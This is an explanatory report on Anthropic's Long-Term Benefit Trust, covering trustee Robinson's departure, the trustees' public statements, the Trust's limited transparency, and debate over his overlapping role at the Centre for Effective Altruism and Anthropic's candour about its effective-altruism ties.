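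Anthropic argues for a wider range of trustees because AI will affect much more than technology. It named global health, international security and the working of democratic institutions when it announced Fontaine's appointment. Effects on these areas are part of the public benefit that the Trust exists to protect, and safety researchers have no special knowledge of most of them. Someone who has led a central bank or a large scientific project has also had practice judging people, which trustees need when they choose directors, and may find it easier to stand up to a powerful chief executive.

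This is a good argument for having an economist and a security expert on the Trust, but a weaker one for having no safety researcher. If none of the trustees can tell when one of Anthropic's safety reports is too optimistic, they must rely on the company's staff or on advisers. After Stubbs joined, the Trust still had one open seat for someone with that expertise.

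## What have Robinson and the Trust said in public, and did his two roles conflict?

Robinson seems to have commented publicly on Anthropic and the Trust only once, in three sentences that the company published when it announced his departure on 21 January 2026. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has spoken more often, but nearly always to welcome a new trustee or director. There is no public evidence that Robinson's job at the Centre for Effective Altruism changed what he did as a trustee, or that being a trustee changed what he did at the Centre, although people had reasonable grounds to ask whether the roles conflicted.

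### Robinson's parting statement

Robinson said he was honoured to have served during the Trust's "formative years". He said he admired the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit, and was impressed by how far that commitment had "endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved". He also said he was grateful that the company was still led by people who cared deeply about its mission. He spoke as a departing trustee, though Anthropic gave his title at the Centre beside his name.

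His main claim was that growth had not weakened the leaders' commitment. He was better placed than most people to judge this, because trustees received safety reports and could ask the company for information. But he gave no example of the leaders putting safety ahead of revenue. He also mentioned no disagreement between the trustees and the company, and no occasion when the trustees used their powers or considered using them.

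Robinson's praise is weak evidence because few people criticise a company in a farewell note on the company's own website. Kanika Bahl, who left at the same time, wrote similarly about how seriously the leaders approached safety. Robinson also based his confidence on the leaders' character, but Anthropic created the Trust so that the public would not have to rely only on its leaders' good intentions.

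When Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that Robinson would become the Centre's chief executive, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, which the Centre runs, asked where to learn about his views. He replied that he planned to publish posts there. His later comments on the forum mostly concern the Centre's staff, events and communications, and none appears to discuss Anthropic or the Trust. In the closest one, he thanked the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for being open about its 2025 shift in strategy towards AI, but did not say whether he agreed with the shift.

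### What the trustees have said as a group

Shah usually speaks for the Trust, and he does so mainly in Anthropic's announcements:

| Date | Occasion | What Shah said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joined the Trust | The Trust was continuing to mature, and Fontaine brought a critical perspective on security |
| January 2026 | Robinson and Bahl left | They had helped build the Trust "from the ground up", and he was proud of what they had built together |
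| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joined the board | The Trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance stockholders' interests and the mission |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joined the Trust | Trustees should have expertise, independence and sound judgement |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joined the Trust | Stubbs had led large, complex scientific projects |

Shah gave the most informative description, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. He said the trustees choose the directors and the directors do the balancing, which matches the Trust's formal powers. He didn't mention that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, which Anthropic had mentioned when it announced Robinson's departure in January.

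Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust became firmer over time. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic called it an independent body "designed to help Anthropic achieve its public benefit mission", and it used the same words in January 2026. By July, it said the Trust "works to hold Anthropic to its mission" and provides a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. By then the Trust had gained the right to fill four of the seven board seats, which may explain the change. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and had confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, as Kahn reported.

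New trustees have mostly praised Anthropic. Fontaine said his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had made clear that the company took the challenges of AI seriously. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later left the Trust for a job at Anthropic, praised its leaders' "genuine commitment" to thinking about their work's effects on society. Bernanke was more cautious, saying that the range of possible outcomes from AI was enormous and that Anthropic had created its structure "to try to ensure" that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

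None of the trustees appears to have commented publicly on any of Anthropic's disputed decisions. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have objected to the company's work for Amazon and the military, and have accused its leaders of lobbying to weaken AI regulation. The trustees may have raised such matters privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed with the company, persuaded it to change course, objected without success or never discussed the issues.

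### What an outsider would need to know

To judge the trustees' work, an outsider would need to know what they asked Anthropic for, what advice they gave, and whether the company followed it. It would also help to know how they chose directors and whether they ever considered removing one. The trustees could publish some of this without revealing company secrets. For example, they could report each year how often they met, how many requests for information Anthropic refused, and whether any serious disagreement remained unresolved.

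The trustees are not obliged to do this. According to loops, the Trust does not have to make public filings about the unpublished agreement that governs it. The share offering increased interest in the subject but did not immediately bring much more openness. Bilanz reported in October 2026 that executives had recently talked to potential investors about fast-growing revenue and improving technology, while details of the Trust stayed largely hidden.

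People disagree about what to conclude from so little information. One commenter on AI Lab Watch's 2024 post thought outsiders should expect structures like the Trust to be mediocre, especially in extreme situations, until they saw significant evidence otherwise. The commenter acknowledged such evidence might be hard to publish, but still would not give a company the benefit of the doubt.

In a different online discussion, an Anthropic employee took a more favourable view, calling the Trust a backstop meant to make sure the company kept putting its mission first. The employee had seen no problems with how it did this. If that is right, one would expect no visible conflict between the Trust and the company while the company behaves well. But there would also be none if the Trust were too weak or too deferential to act, so the lack of visible conflict does not favour either view.

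### The concern about his two roles

The earliest detailed concern about Robinson's position appeared in the forum discussion of his appointment to the Centre. A commenter who wanted him to get the job praised his management skills and called him sharp, thoughtful and reasonable, but had reservations about his ties to Anthropic and to Open Philanthropy, his former employer and the source of most of the Centre's funding.

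The commenter feared that people in the movement would find it harder to speak out against Anthropic if the head of the Centre was affiliated with it. They thought this drawback was real but probably worth accepting for a chief executive of Robinson's calibre. They would still have preferred him to have weaker ties to Anthropic, a view they held with medium to high confidence. They also disclosed that they lived with two Anthropic employees, an example of the overlap between the company and the movement.

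The Centre runs conferences and a forum that matter to many careers in effective altruism. While Robinson was both running the Centre and serving as a trustee, someone hoping to speak at a conference or work for the Centre might have hesitated to criticize Anthropic, even if he had done nothing wrong and would never have held the criticism against them.

Someone else compared the situation to OpenAI's, where board member Helen Toner's mild criticism of the company nearly became a reason to push her off the board. The comparison suggests that Robinson might have kept quiet to protect his own seat, but it is imperfect because his fellow trustees, not Anthropic's directors or executives, decided whether to renew his term.

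In the comments on a 2025 forum post, one person urged effective altruism to distance itself from Anthropic. Another commenter objected that it made no sense to ask such a varied movement to make such pronouncements. The reply was that the movement's main organisations could still shun the company, for example by making it unwelcome at the Centre's large conferences. If the Centre had seriously considered this proposal, Robinson, as its chief executive, would have been deciding how to treat a company he helped to oversee.

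The Centre sometimes excludes organisations. Robinson announced, apparently in 2026, that it would stop giving a platform to Manifund, a charitable funder that had hired a former FTX insider after she served a prison sentence for fraud. The Centre would not, for instance, offer Manifund recruiting booths at its events. Writing as chief executive, Robinson said it was fair for people and institutions to speak up when an organisation acted against the community's norms.

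Robinson was evidently willing to criticise an organisation by name, but he does not seem to have criticised Anthropic in public. The two cases are not very similar, since he had managed the aftermath of FTX's collapse himself, and a trustee who objects to something at Anthropic can raise it privately with its leaders and directors. His silence might reflect a conflict of interest, but it might equally reflect discretion or approval.

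Robinson was open about both roles, but disclosure does not settle who should make a decision that affects both organisations. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the person with the conflict stays out of the decision. The Effective Ventures boards used recusal when they chose him to lead the Centre, because he was running the American charity at the time. Neither the Centre nor the Trust appears to have published a recusal rule for decisions about Anthropic.

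Jason Matheny resigned from the Trust over a potential conflict with his work at RAND in the same month that Effective Ventures announced Robinson's new job. Matheny had a stronger reason to leave than Robinson did, because RAND's policy work could affect AI companies directly, while the Centre's conferences and groups do not. But his resignation shows that at least one trustee thought another job could be incompatible with serving on the Trust.

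### Did Anthropic play down its links to effective altruism?

Robinson's two roles also became part of a wider argument about Anthropic's honesty. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, the pseudonymous burner2 (2025) objected to remarks that two people at the company made to Wired. Daniela Amodei said she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

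In reply, burner2 listed connections between the company and the movement. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the early signers of a pledge to give money to effective charities, and three of the movement's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic. burner2 also listed connections for everyone then on the Trust. Robinson ran the Centre, Shah had been a managing director at the charity evaluator GiveWell and had spoken at effective altruism conferences, and Bahl's charity had long received GiveWell grants.

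The post's complaint was that Anthropic was evasive about something anyone could check. It did not criticise the trustees for these connections or ask Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist organisation. In the comments, burner2 also wrote that the Trust had veto power over the company. Bilanz later described the Trust's powers in a similar way, but the published accounts of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation support only a power over directors and a right to receive notice.

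Much of the discussion was about what Daniela Amodei could reasonably claim not to know. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and had joined Anthropic two months earlier. One commenter found a 2017 wedding page where the couple said they were both excited about effective altruism. Some thought it unfair to cite a wedding page, while others replied that the public had a legitimate interest in the affiliations of people running a leading AI company.

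Her defenders distinguished between sharing some of the movement's ideas and belonging to it. One compared Anthropic to a company whose founder used to be Catholic and still has Catholic investors and employees, and argued that such a founder could honestly say it was not a Catholic company. The commenter also doubted that Bahl was an effective altruist, because she had worked in global health since before the movement existed and a charity need not share its donors' beliefs. But he accepted that the link was stronger than he had first thought, because he believed Open Philanthropy had been her charity's main funder for years.

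An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist thought the company had far more in common with the movement than almost any other large company did, but far less than actual effective altruist organisations. He said the remarks were misleading on their own, but that it is hard to come across well when a journalist picks out a few sentences. One of the two people Wired quoted also seems to have joined the discussion to say that her remark was true and came from a longer, better explanation.

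The critics were right that the remarks, at least as Wired printed them, understated the connection. When the article appeared, Robinson was head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and one of three Trustees, and the Trust had the right to elect most of Anthropic's board. But a few sentences in one article are not enough to show a policy of concealment, and Anthropic had named Robinson and his employer when it announced the Trust.

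The argument resumed after Robinson left. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the share offering had made many Anthropic employees very rich, and that some of them were effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". The forum's critics mostly wanted Anthropic to acknowledge its ties to effective altruism, whereas Shultz objected to the movement's growing wealth itself.

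### Did the overlap change any decisions?

Robinson's two roles created an apparent conflict of interest, because a reasonable observer could wonder whether one affected how he performed the other. No public evidence shows that it did. Such evidence would have to concern a particular decision, for example if the Centre had removed criticism of Anthropic from its forum or Robinson had voted for a director to please the movement's donors.

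The criticism that did appear counts somewhat against the worry. While Robinson led the Centre, its forum carried Zach Stein-Perlman's argument that the Trust might be powerless, burner2's post, and many hostile comments. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* asked why effective altruists were friendly with a company that was speeding up AI development and might contribute to a catastrophe. But people who decided to keep quiet would have left no trace, and burner2's pseudonym may suggest some caution.

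The movement's friendliness towards Anthropic also has a simpler explanation than Robinson's influence. Someone replying to the same post said that many people were happy to see Anthropic's jobs advertised and to have prominent figures join it because they thought it less likely than other AI companies to kill everyone. They could have believed this no matter who ran the Centre.

There was also a good case for having someone like Robinson on the Trust. Many effective altruists worried about catastrophic risks from AI before most people did, and a trustee who shares that concern has a reason to take the mission seriously. The Anthropic employee in the 2025 discussion pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with effective altruism. As head of the Centre, Robinson was well placed to hear their arguments and bring them to the other trustees,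 though it is not known whether he did.

Robinson held no Anthropic equity, but the rule against Trustees holding it did not cover his employer's interests. The Centre depended on Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders had also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and one forum commenter estimated in 2025 that people aligned with effective altruism might own $5 billion to $30 billion or more of the company's equity.

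Another commenter argued that the prospect of this money gave the whole movement a conflict of interest, which might lead effective altruists to go easy on Anthropic, be harder on OpenAI, or favour policies that suited Anthropic. The commenter suggested separating the people who decide on grants from funders with a stake in the company. Robinson's resignation from the Trust when he joined the Centre would have avoided the most visible overlap, but the Centre would still have had reason to hope that Anthropic did well.
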